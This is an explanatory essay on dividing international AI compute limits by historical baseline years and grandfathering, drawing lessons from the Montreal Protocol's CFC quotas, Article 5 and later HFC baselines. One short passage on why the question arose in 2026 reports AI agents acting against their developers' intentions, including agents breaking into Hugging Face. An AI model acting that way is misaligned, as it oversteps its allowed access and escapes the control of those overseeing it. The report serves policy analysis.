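# Historical baselines and grandfathering in limits on AI compute

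## Compute, quotas and who holds the chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have proposed that countries limit it by agreement, much as they limit fish catches or greenhouse gas emissions. Any such limit requires a way to divide the total among countries and companies. One method is to give each party a share in proportion to what it held or used in an earlier year. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used 1986 as its reference year. No compute quota between states is in force, so the question for AI is still how to design one.

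### Why chips are a candidate for limits

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Of these, only compute requires a large physical installation, which can't be carried across a border on a memory stick as code can. *AI chips*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the price of one processor at tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, an amount that is hard to hide in financial accounts.

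Few firms make AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a usable part. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this allowed Epoch AI to estimate national shares of AI compute from customs records. Treaty inspectors could start from the same records.

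They would miss some chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smugglers have to divert a chip from its lawful route and then resell it, so Epoch AI estimated the quantity twice, once from allegations of diversion and once from the resale market inside China. The two results overlap substantially, but the top of the combined range is more than five times the bottom. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but nobody has yet counted them precisely enough for a quota.

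Governments care about the count because more compute lets a country do AI research faster and run more AI workers. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can run only some experiments in parallel. The number of AI workers grows more directly with compute, so a country with nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many. These estimates are rough, but they explain why a negotiator would fight over a few percentage points of a quota.

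### Stocks, flows and the unit of account

Counting chips is misleading because they differ in computing power, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. To calculate it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

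A total of this kind is a stock, the amount that a country or company holds on a given date. A flow is an amount per period, and a treaty might limit two flows of compute. One is the number of chips that a party buys or makes in a year. The other is the number of operations its chips perform in a year, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The stock of chips sets a ceiling on the number of operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, and a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A million H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year.

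A limit on purchases does not affect chips already in use. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) points out that chips last for several years, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. A limit on the total number of chips held would cover those chips, but enforcing it would require locating them.

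Quarterly chip shipments are now very large compared with past stocks. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies together held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate quoted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the stock on any date is less than a year old, so the date of a count matters a great deal for compute.

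### Four terms, with two countries

Suppose that country A holds 900,000 H100-equivalents and country B holds 100,000, and that nobody else has any.

A quota is the amount of a limited thing that one party may hold, make or use. If A and B agree on a joint ceiling of 1 million and allot 700,000 to A and 300,000 to B, those two numbers are their quotas, however the parties chose them, whether by bargaining, by population or from past records.

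The baseline year is the past year, or average of several years, whose recorded holdings determine each party's quota. The choice of year can matter as much as the size of the limit. Suppose A held 900,000 chips and B held 100,000 in 2025, but in 2023 A held 240,000 and B held 60,000. B would get a tenth of the total limit if shares were based on 2025, and a fifth if they were based on 2023. The parties could also use a rolling baseline, recalculated at intervals from recent holdings.

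Grandfathering is the rule that turns the ledger into quotas by simple proportion. If the ceiling is L and party i held hᵢ in the baseline year, its quota is

qᵢ = L × hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

With 2025 as the baseline and a ceiling of 500,000 chips, A may keep 450,000 and B 50,000. Each gives up half of its chips, and the ratio between them stays at nine to one. A is the incumbent, the party with a large share when the parties set the baseline. B is the latecomer if it expects or wants to grow. A treaty could also use a baseline year without grandfathering, for example by recording 2025 holdings and then requiring A to halve its own while allowing B to double.

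A uniform threshold sets the same absolute limit for every party, regardless of its recorded holdings. At a limit of 300,000 H100-equivalents each, A would have to retire 600,000 while B could triple its holdings. At 1 million each, neither would have to change anything on the first day. So a uniform threshold can require large cuts from the incumbent or leave its lead untouched, depending on the level. The same is true of a uniform limit on the FLOP each developer can use in a single training run.

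### The present distribution between countries

The two-country example is close to the real proportions, although published estimates disagree about how close. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a memo from Oxford's AI governance programme and partner institutions. It puts the October 2025 totals at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, which makes the ratio of American to Chinese compute 4.7 to 1. Estimates of this ratio from 2026 are mostly higher. AI Frontiers put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April, and Parrack used about 9 to 1 in October.

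The newest country figures come from trade data that Epoch AI published on October 27, 2026. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

| Source | Date | What it counts | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | October 2025 | Known GPU clusters, by location | 4.7 to 1 |
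| AI Frontiers | April 2026 | National stock of chips, weighted by performance | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | National AI compute | about 9 to 1 |

Coverage accounts for much of the spread. Abecassis and colleagues took their numbers from Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which lists large installations that researchers have identified. It covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to *Epoch AI*, a news brief from Tech Jacks Solutions. The three figures in the memo add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's world total is 17.1 million. The gaps are probably worst for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which compared national capacity using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.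 Chinese companies held 1.16 million at the end of 2025, five times the memo's figure for China. The American number is also far too low. The memo's figures are enough to show how far the middle powers lag, which is their purpose, but a treaty that copied them into an annex would divide up less than a tenth of the world's chips.

Compute can also be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) caution in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind the cluster dataset, that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. An American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as foreign compute by location and American compute by ownership. If a Chinese firm rents capacity there, neither method would credit that compute to China.

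Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips, which can shift the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If the American share at the end of 2025 was 75 percent, an earlier Epoch AI estimate that 何 cites, the United States had about 12.8 million of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or 11 times the 1.16 million held by Chinese companies. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to about 7 to 1. Under grandfathering, counting those chips would raise China's quota by more than half.

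Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. There are also different measures of computing power. The H100-equivalent counts arithmetic but ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a trained model is answering requests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

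Some inputs are also uncertain. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration estimated that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while analysts at SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. All of these methods show the United States far ahead, but none gives a number that both governments would be likely to accept.

### The distribution between companies

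Ownership is even more concentrated among firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses rather than owns. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five medians add up to a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total, so others use most of the world's AI compute.

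A company quota based on ownership would thus go largely to the companies that rent out their chips, while one based on use would go to the developers. If quotas were based on use, the choice of baseline year would matter a great deal, because OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

### Why division became a live question in 2026

Until 2026, most of this interested mainly export-control specialists. Then, in a series of incidents, AI agents acted against their developers' intentions. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, called for developers to slow down. President Trump rejected the calls. Such a slowdown is called pacing, as in the title of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Parrack uses the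 word to mean that a laboratory deliberately does frontier research more slowly than it could, perhaps under a ceiling on research compute, while the sale and use of finished models go on as before.

A cap on research compute must set a number for each laboratory and, if it is international, for each country. Parrack's case for pacing already relies on such numbers. Parrack argues that the United States can slow down because it could set its research compute at twice China's, still extend its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. This holds only while the American advantage in chips lasts. An international limit would remove that advantage if it gave China a much larger share, or make it law if it froze the present ratio.

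Published proposals that name a historical baseline year for compute are hard to find. The better-known draft AI agreements rely mainly on absolute thresholds, so the working details of a baseline have to come from treaties on other subjects.

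## How the 1986 baseline worked in the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foams and cleaning fluids for electronic parts. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone. In September 1987 governments met in Montreal and agreed to limit both.

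The negotiators set limits for countries and left each government to deal with its own factories and users. McDonald (1989) explains this choice in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy. Less than 2 percent of the chemicals escape during manufacture. The rest leaks out later, from users too numerous and scattered to monitor. It is much easier to count what a country makes, imports and exports each year, and the negotiators compared that count with the same country's figures for 1986.

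### Calculated levels

A tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each a weight. The ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of a chemical is the damage per tonne relative to CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1.0. The solvent CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8, and halon-1301 has an ODP of 10. These weights do for chemicals what the H100-equivalent does for chips. A party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the ODP and adds up the results to get its calculated level:

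calculated level = sum over all chemicals of (tonnes × ODP).

It does this separately for production, imports and exports, and then works out its consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Under this definition, a country consumes a tonne of CFC in the year it makes or imports it, even if the gas stays sealed in a refrigerator for fifteen years. The treaty therefore limits the yearly flow of CFCs but not the existing stock, which was large. McDonald cites an industry estimate that more than $100 billion of installed equipment in the United States depended on CFCs or suitable alternatives.

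The weights make a big difference for halons. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists the tonnage of each chemical that parties reported for 1986. The three halons came to about 25,900 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of the itemised total. After weighting, they came to about 166,900 tonnes, almost 15 percent of the weighted total. Negotiators signed the Protocol before they had finished the list of weights. The 1987 text leaves the ODP of halon-2402 "to be determined", and the parties set it at 6.0 in May 1989.

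The treaty sets one limit for the five CFCs as a group and another for the three halons. Within each group, a party can choose its own mix. It can replace a tonne of CFC-11 with 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113, but it cannot use fewer halons in order to use more CFCs.

A party that makes the chemicals has separate limits on production and consumption. Exports lower its consumption figure but not its production figure, so a large exporter can be well below its consumption limit and close to its production limit. Destroying the chemicals by an approved method lowers the production figure. McDonald reports that Japan was developing five destruction techniques partly to earn this credit, which would leave it more CFCs to use at home and export.

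### A freeze, then cuts

The 1987 schedule for CFCs had three steps. From July 1989 each party had to keep its consumption at or below its 1986 level. From July 1993 the limit fell to 80 percent of that level, and from July 1998 to 50 percent. Production followed the same percentages, with some leeway described below. Halons faced only a freeze at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. Parties could cancel the last CFC cut only by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption.

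This grandfathering kept the quotas of the parties bound by the schedule in the same ratios as their 1986 levels. Because 1986 was already over when the negotiators signed, no government could raise its quota by making more CFCs. The 1986 figures also determined when the treaty would take effect, since it needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption that year.

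That total was an estimate. Each party had three months after joining to report its 1986 data, or its best estimate if it had no records. The Ozone Secretariat used a world consumption figure of 1,140,000 tonnes to bring the treaty into force, and later raised it to about 1,172,000 as countries replaced the Secretariat's estimates with their own reports. The correction was less than 3 percent, whereas estimates of Chinese and American compute differ by far more.

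A recent baseline gives no credit for earlier cuts, and the United States had already made the easiest one. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, eight years before the baseline year. The European Community did not, and in 1986 spray cans still accounted for 52.6 percent of its consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. McDonald points out that the Community could more or less meet the 50 percent cut by giving up spray cans, for which cheap substitutes existed. To make the same percentage cut, American firms had to use less in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, where substitutes were harder to develop, so it cost them much more.

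### Exceptions and whom they served

Four provisions let parties depart from the plain 1986 figures without being poor countries.

Negotiators wrote one exception to the 1986 baseline for the Soviet Union, although the text does not name the country. The Soviet five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 already provided for new CFC plants, which had produced nothing in the baseline year. The treaty lets a party add the output of such plants to its 1986 production if it started building them, or signed the contracts for them, before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature. The party's national legislation must also have provided for the plants before 1 January 1987, and the plants had to be complete by the end of 1990. The added production must not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kg per person a year. With about 280 million people, the Soviet Union could therefore consume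 up to roughly 140,000 tonnes a year. The dates prevented other governments from announcing a factory during the talks and then claiming a quota for it.

Another provision served countries with small CFC industries, where one or two small plants might become unprofitable as total output fell. Under the 1987 text, a party that had produced less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 could transfer production to another party, or receive it, as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limits. The treaty's term for this is industrial rationalization. McDonald notes that it also suited multinational firms, which could close a plant in one country and move its production right to another. In 1990 the parties dropped the 25,000-tonne condition, and any party can now transfer production, as the consolidated treaty text shows (*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*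 (1987)).

The European Community wanted to count as a single consumer. The treaty allows the members of a regional economic organisation to meet their consumption limits jointly, if all of them and the organisation itself are parties. Consumption in one member state can then grow as long as another cuts by more. Joint compliance also simplifies the accounts, because trade among the twelve members cancels out. In the 1987 text this option covered only consumption, so each producing member kept its own production limit. The parties extended it to production in 2016, but only for HFCs, a newer class of chemicals.

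The fourth departure allowed factories in rich countries to keep supplying poor ones. A producer could exceed its limit by 10 percent of its 1986 production during the freeze and the 80 percent stage, and by 15 percent at the 50 percent stage, which raised its ceilings to 110, 90 and 65 percent of 1986 production. It could use the extra only to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries or to take over production from another party. Developing countries got a supply without building factories, and existing producers kept customers they would otherwise have lost. Only 13 parties, counting the European Community as one, reported to the Ozone Secretariat that they had made any of the chemicals in 1986.

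### Article 5

Developing countries' main objection to the 1986 baseline was that a quota based on it would have held most of the world to a small fraction of what Europeans and Americans used per person. According to the Ozone Secretariat, developed countries accounted for about 88 percent of world consumption that year, measured in unweighted tonnes, and developing countries for about 12 percent. With populations rounded to 1.2 billion and 3.7 billion, that is about 0.9 kg per person in developed countries and 0.04 kg in developing ones.

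Article 5 of the treaty lets a developing country delay each limit by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per head. The freeze for these countries therefore began in July 1999 instead of July 1989. During the delay, their consumption could grow as long as it stayed at or below 0.3 kg per head.

When the delay ends, the country's baseline is its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per head, whichever is lower, rather than its 1986 figure. UNEP's *Article 5* gives the current version, which applies the same test to production, so a developing country that built CFC plants in the meantime also has a production baseline.

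Unlike the 1986 baseline, a baseline set in future years gives countries a reason to consume more before it is fixed. Each extra tonne a country consumed in 1995, 1996 or 1997 raised its later quota by a third of a tonne, because the quota was based on the average of those three years. The limit of 0.3 kg per head restricted how far a government could raise its quota this way. Countries also had a reason to stay below the limit, since those above it did not qualify for the delay.

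The treaty does not define "developing country". *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) found that a committee of ten parties that members set up to deal with breaches of the treaty played a central part in deciding how to classify and reclassify countries under Article 5.

### A high-use and a low-use country

Highland is an invented country of 50 million people. In 1986 it made 40,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 20,000 tonnes of CFC-113, exported 6,000 tonnes of the CFC-12 and imported nothing. Its calculated production, weighted by each gas's ozone-depleting potential, was 40,000 × 1.0 + 20,000 × 0.8 = 56,000 tonnes. Subtracting exports gives consumption of 50,000 tonnes, or 1 kg per head.

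Lowland has 100 million people and consumes 5,000 tonnes in 1986, all of it imported. That is 0.05 kg per person, so Lowland qualifies under Article 5. It may increase its consumption to 0.3 kg per person, or 30,000 tonnes. If it averages 20,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997, its baseline is 20,000 tonnes, because that is below 30,000. The table compares the two countries' consumption limits under the 1987 terms and shows what Lowland would have received without Article 5.

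| Consumption limit, in weighted tonnes | Highland | Lowland under Article 5 | Lowland on a 1986 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 50,000 (from 1989) | 20,000 (from 1999) | 5,000 (from 1989) |
| 80 percent of baseline | 40,000 (from 1993) | 16,000 (from 2003) | 4,000 (from 1993) |
| 50 percent of baseline | 25,000 (from 1998) | 10,000 (from 2008) | 2,500 (from 1998) |

If both countries had a 1986 baseline, Highland would keep ten times Lowland's quota at every step, whereas under Article 5 its quota ends up 2.5 times as large. From July 1998 to July 1999, Lowland could legally have consumed more than Highland, because its ceiling was still 30,000 tonnes and Highland's had fallen to 25,000. The gap per person narrows from 20 to 1 in 1986 to 5 to 1 at the end. Article 5 let the low-use country partly catch up, then fixed a new ratio that depended on how fast that country's use had grown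 by the mid-1990s.

Highland's production limits differ from its consumption limits. At the 50 percent stage it may make 28,000 tonnes under the general rule and another 8,400 tonnes for developing countries, or 36,400 in all. It can sell the extra 8,400 tonnes to Lowland, where they count toward Lowland's consumption.

### India, China and the London meeting

On paper, these terms gave the largest developing countries a high limit on consumption. India and China had a combined population of about 1.9 billion in the late 1980s. At 0.3 kg per head, they could have consumed some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of world consumption in 1986. Neither had signed by June 1989, although 41 parties had ratified by then.

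McDonald reports a belief at the time that the two governments were waiting to see what help developing countries would get in moving to other chemicals. This account comes from a US government laboratory, not from either government, but it fits the terms they had been offered. The 1987 text obliged the rich parties only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of subsidies, aid and credits. It did not specify an amount, a fund or who had to pay.

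The extra allowance was also losing its value. In the spring of 1989 the parties met in Helsinki and issued a non-binding declaration in favour of ending CFC production by 2000. If the rich countries were giving up CFCs, a country that used its allowance to build CFC plants and refrigerators would soon have to replace them. It would then need the more expensive technology that firms in rich countries were developing, and a larger quota would not provide the money for it. The parties discussed a central fund in Helsinki but did not decide whether to create one.

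The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They also had to draw up a list of products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. A country that hoped to export such goods therefore had a reason to join, even if it disliked its quota.

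The parties changed the terms when they met in London in June 1990. They created what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra cost of giving up the chemicals, and added an article on technology transfer. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how seriously the fund's executive committee of 14 countries took its job. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies in charge of the projects, because the plans were confusing and overlapped. Much of the money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in developed countries, so those firms also gained from the fund.

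The new text also tied the developing countries' obligations to this help. Under the current Article 5, their ability to comply "will depend upon" the financial cooperation and the technology transfer. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet a limit because the help was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do. This does not permanently excuse the country, but it means the parties discuss the shortfall in funding at the same meeting as the missed limit.

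The London Amendment also changed the voting rules. Under the 1987 rules, the parties could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, but only if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. This gave large users extra voting weight. Rich countries consumed most of the CFCs, so developing countries could not pass anything without rich countries' support, however many developing countries joined. DeSombre explains that the amendment replaced the consumption test with a double majority, so a decision now needs most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.

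China accepted the amendment on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Several things had changed at once, so it is unclear from their accession which change mattered most, but it does show that delay and a generous ceiling had not been enough by themselves to bring them in.

The fund also improved the baseline data used to set the quotas. Victor found that many developing countries were slow to report this data, and that the treaty's compliance committee helped make grants conditional on reporting it. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding, the country reported its data almost at once. The committee also called in 16 parties that had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Victor adds that the committee dealt almost entirely with missing data and paid little attention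 to whether the reported numbers were right.

After London, the parties kept 1986 as the baseline for developed countries and changed the percentages. At Copenhagen in 1992, they set the CFC limit at 25 percent of the 1986 level from 1994 and at zero from 1996, apart from essential uses. Once the limit was zero, a larger baseline no longer gave a country a higher limit.

### New baseline years for HFCs

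Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali to limit HFCs as well, and developing countries disagreed about how late their baseline years should be. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) lists what each group had asked for that July. India wanted a baseline of 2028 to 2030, with a freeze in 2031. The Gulf states asked for 2024 to 2026, and China and Pakistan for years between 2019 and 2025. The African Group, the Pacific islands and a large group of Latin American countries were content with 2017 to 2019, which the European Union and other rich countries had also proposed for them.

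The final text puts developing countries in two groups. Most base their limits on their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, with a freeze from 2024 and a final limit of 20 percent of the baseline from 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states use 2024 to 2026, with a freeze from 2028 and a final limit of 15 percent from 2047. Both groups add 65 percent of their HCFC baseline to the average, so that a country still using the older chemicals gets a quota for replacing them. Unlike the CFC rules, the HFC rules have no ceiling per person. India's terms for accepting a limit were still largely about money, and it had also tried to have the treaty define the "full conversion costs" of a plant, including patents, research and the profit lost when a factory closes.

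### Production rights for American companies

The treaty gives each country a total and lets the government decide how to divide it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this. It proposed its rule on 14 December 1987 and planned to complete it by 1 August 1988, the date on EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The agency applied the treaty's method to firms by giving each company that had made or imported the chemicals in 1986 free rights in proportion to its 1986 amount. A firm with 40 percent of American production in 1986 could make 40 percent of whatever the treaty allowed the country in later years. A new firm received no rights and had to buy them from a company that held some.

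Because the rights belonged to companies, foreign firms could acquire them by buying those companies. McDonald lists seven American producers of CFCs and halons and notes that foreign firms were buying some of them. Atochem, part of the French group Elf Aquitaine, had bought Racon, the smallest CFC producer, and Elf Aquitaine had made an offer for Pennwalt, the third largest. McDonald attributes the Racon purchase to the company's HCFC business and distribution network, so the CFC rights were probably not the main attraction, but a French group would still end up with part of the American quota.

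Free production rights can make a firm richer while it produces less. Suppose a company makes 100 million pounds of CFCs a year at a cost of 80 cents a pound and sells them for $1, for a profit of $20 million. The government then halves its output, and the scarcity raises the price to $2. The company now earns $1.20 on each of 50 million pounds, or $60 million, which is triple its earlier profit. The increase is a windfall, since the firm did nothing to earn it except hold a market share in 1986. Actual buyers had few cheap alternatives. According to DeSombre, many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced.

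Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to take this windfall for the Treasury. In the example, a tax of $1 a pound would bring in $50 million and leave the company with $10 million. The buyer would still pay $2, because scarcity sets the price as long as the quota restricts sales more than the tax does. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989), a legal review of the EPA rules, had discussed auctions and fees as other ways of handling the rights. With an auction, the government would have collected the scarcity value from the start.

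The real tax used the same weights as the quotas. DeSombre reports that the base rate started at $1.37 a pound and rose to $5.35 by 1995, and that it was multiplied by each chemical's ozone-depletion potential (ODP). A pound of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8, then carried a tax of $4.28. By the mid-1990s the tax had tripled the price of many of the chemicals. This did much more than recover a windfall, because it made substitutes cheaper than the taxed chemicals. Some analysts DeSombre cites credit the tax more than the quotas for the end of CFCs.

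The high price also attracted smugglers, who could draw on production that the treaty still allowed elsewhere. Developing countries had later deadlines under Article 5, and factories in developed countries could still make CFCs for export to them. Some firms from rich countries set up joint ventures in developing countries to continue production there. A smuggler could declare that a cargo was passing through the United States on its way to a country where CFCs were legal, then leave it in the United States. In some American ports, smuggled CFCs were second only to narcotics in value, and industry estimates suggested that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. DeSombre expected the trade to fade as car owners scrapped their old air conditioners, the main source of demand.

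## What a baseline year would do to shares of compute

To find a country's CFC limit for any year, an official multiplied the percentage that the Montreal Protocol allowed that year by the country's 1986 level. For compute, the same rule is

qᵢ(t) = f(t) × bᵢ.

Here bᵢ is the amount that party i held or used in the baseline year, f(t) is the fraction that the agreement permits in year t, and qᵢ(t) is the party's quota. If B is the sum of all the baseline amounts, the quotas add up to f(t) × B, and party i's share of that total is

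qᵢ(t) / (f(t) × B) = bᵢ / B.

The permitted fraction cancels out, so party i's share is bᵢ / B whether the limit is a cut (a fraction below 1), a freeze (exactly 1) or lets everyone grow (above 1). The parties settle the shares when they accept the baseline figures, and later talks about the size of the limit don't change them.

### The same rule at two ratios

The October 2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues, in H100-equivalents, are much too low, but they are good enough for an example that assumes nobody else has any chips.

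| Party | Share | Freeze (f = 1) | Cut (f = 0.5) | Growth (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.7% | 1,079,000 | 539,500 | 2,158,000 |
| China | 16.6% | 231,000 | 115,500 | 462,000 |
| Rest of the G7 | 5.7% | 79,000 | 39,500 | 158,000 |
| American lead over China | | 848,000 | 424,000 | 1,696,000 |

Halving everyone's compute would halve the absolute American lead over China but leave the ratio at 4.7 to 1, and for many purposes only the ratio matters. Parrack, who uses a ratio of 9 to 1, calculates that if China put half its compute into research and American laboratories matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running finished models. That multiple would be the same if both countries first gave up half their chips.

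Some uses of compute need a minimum amount, so a large enough proportional cut can rule them out for the smaller party even though its share stays the same. Suppose a country needs at least 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a competitive model. China would still have enough after a cut to half of the baseline, but a cut to 40 percent would leave it with 92,400, which is too few, while the United States would have 431,600.

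The choice of dataset also matters much more to China than to the United States. If the two countries' combined 1,310,000 H100-equivalents were split 9 to 1, the American baseline would be 1,179,000 and the Chinese one 131,000. The American quota would be 9 percent higher than under the memo's figures, and the Chinese quota 43 percent lower. Cutting everyone to half their baseline would then reduce the gap between the two countries from 1,048,000 to 524,000.

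At a ratio of r to 1, China's share of a joint limit on the two countries is 1 / (1 + r). The next table applies this formula to a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents, using published ratios. The ratio of "roughly seven times" comes from Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution.

| Source of the ratio | US to China | American quota | Chinese quota |
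|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | 4.7 to 1 | 8.24 million | 1.76 million |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | 8.75 million | 1.25 million |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | 9.00 million | 1.00 million |
| AI Frontiers, upper end | 12 to 1 | 9.23 million | 0.77 million |

China's quota in the first row is more than double its quota in the last. The difference is about a million H100-equivalents, almost as much as all Chinese companies combined held at the end of 2025.

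The result is even stranger if each government picks its own source. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that organisers of a Chinese industry conference put the country's capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, or 788 × 10^18 sixteen-bit operations a second. At about 10^15 operations a second for each H100, that is roughly 788,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio would be only 1.4 to 1 if this figure were compared with the memo's American one. That comparison is meaningless because the memo's number is so incomplete, and Epoch AI has since retired the dataset behind it. The Montreal negotiators avoided the problem by writing one consumption formula into the treaty and applying it to every party's returns.

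### An early year or a late one

China would probably want an early baseline year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It may fall further, since Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The trend could reverse if the US allowed more chip sales to China, so the best year for China depends partly on American policy.

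Governments, universities and the older supercomputing nations would also gain from an early baseline year. Epoch AI found that private companies had 40 percent of AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. A 2019 baseline would therefore give most of the rights to the owners of public machines such as Summit, an American government supercomputer. Germany, Japan and France were long among the leaders in supercomputing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI.

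Europe might still prefer to wait. Abecassis and colleagues list five planned "gigafactories" in the European Union, each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Together they would have several times the compute that the memo recorded for the G7 outside the United States. European negotiators could ask for a clause like the one that let the Soviet Union count CFC plants it was still building. But the United States could use the same clause for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, for which the memo cites announced spending of more than $100 billion a year. Counting planned capacity might therefore do little to raise Europe's share.

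### One year or an average

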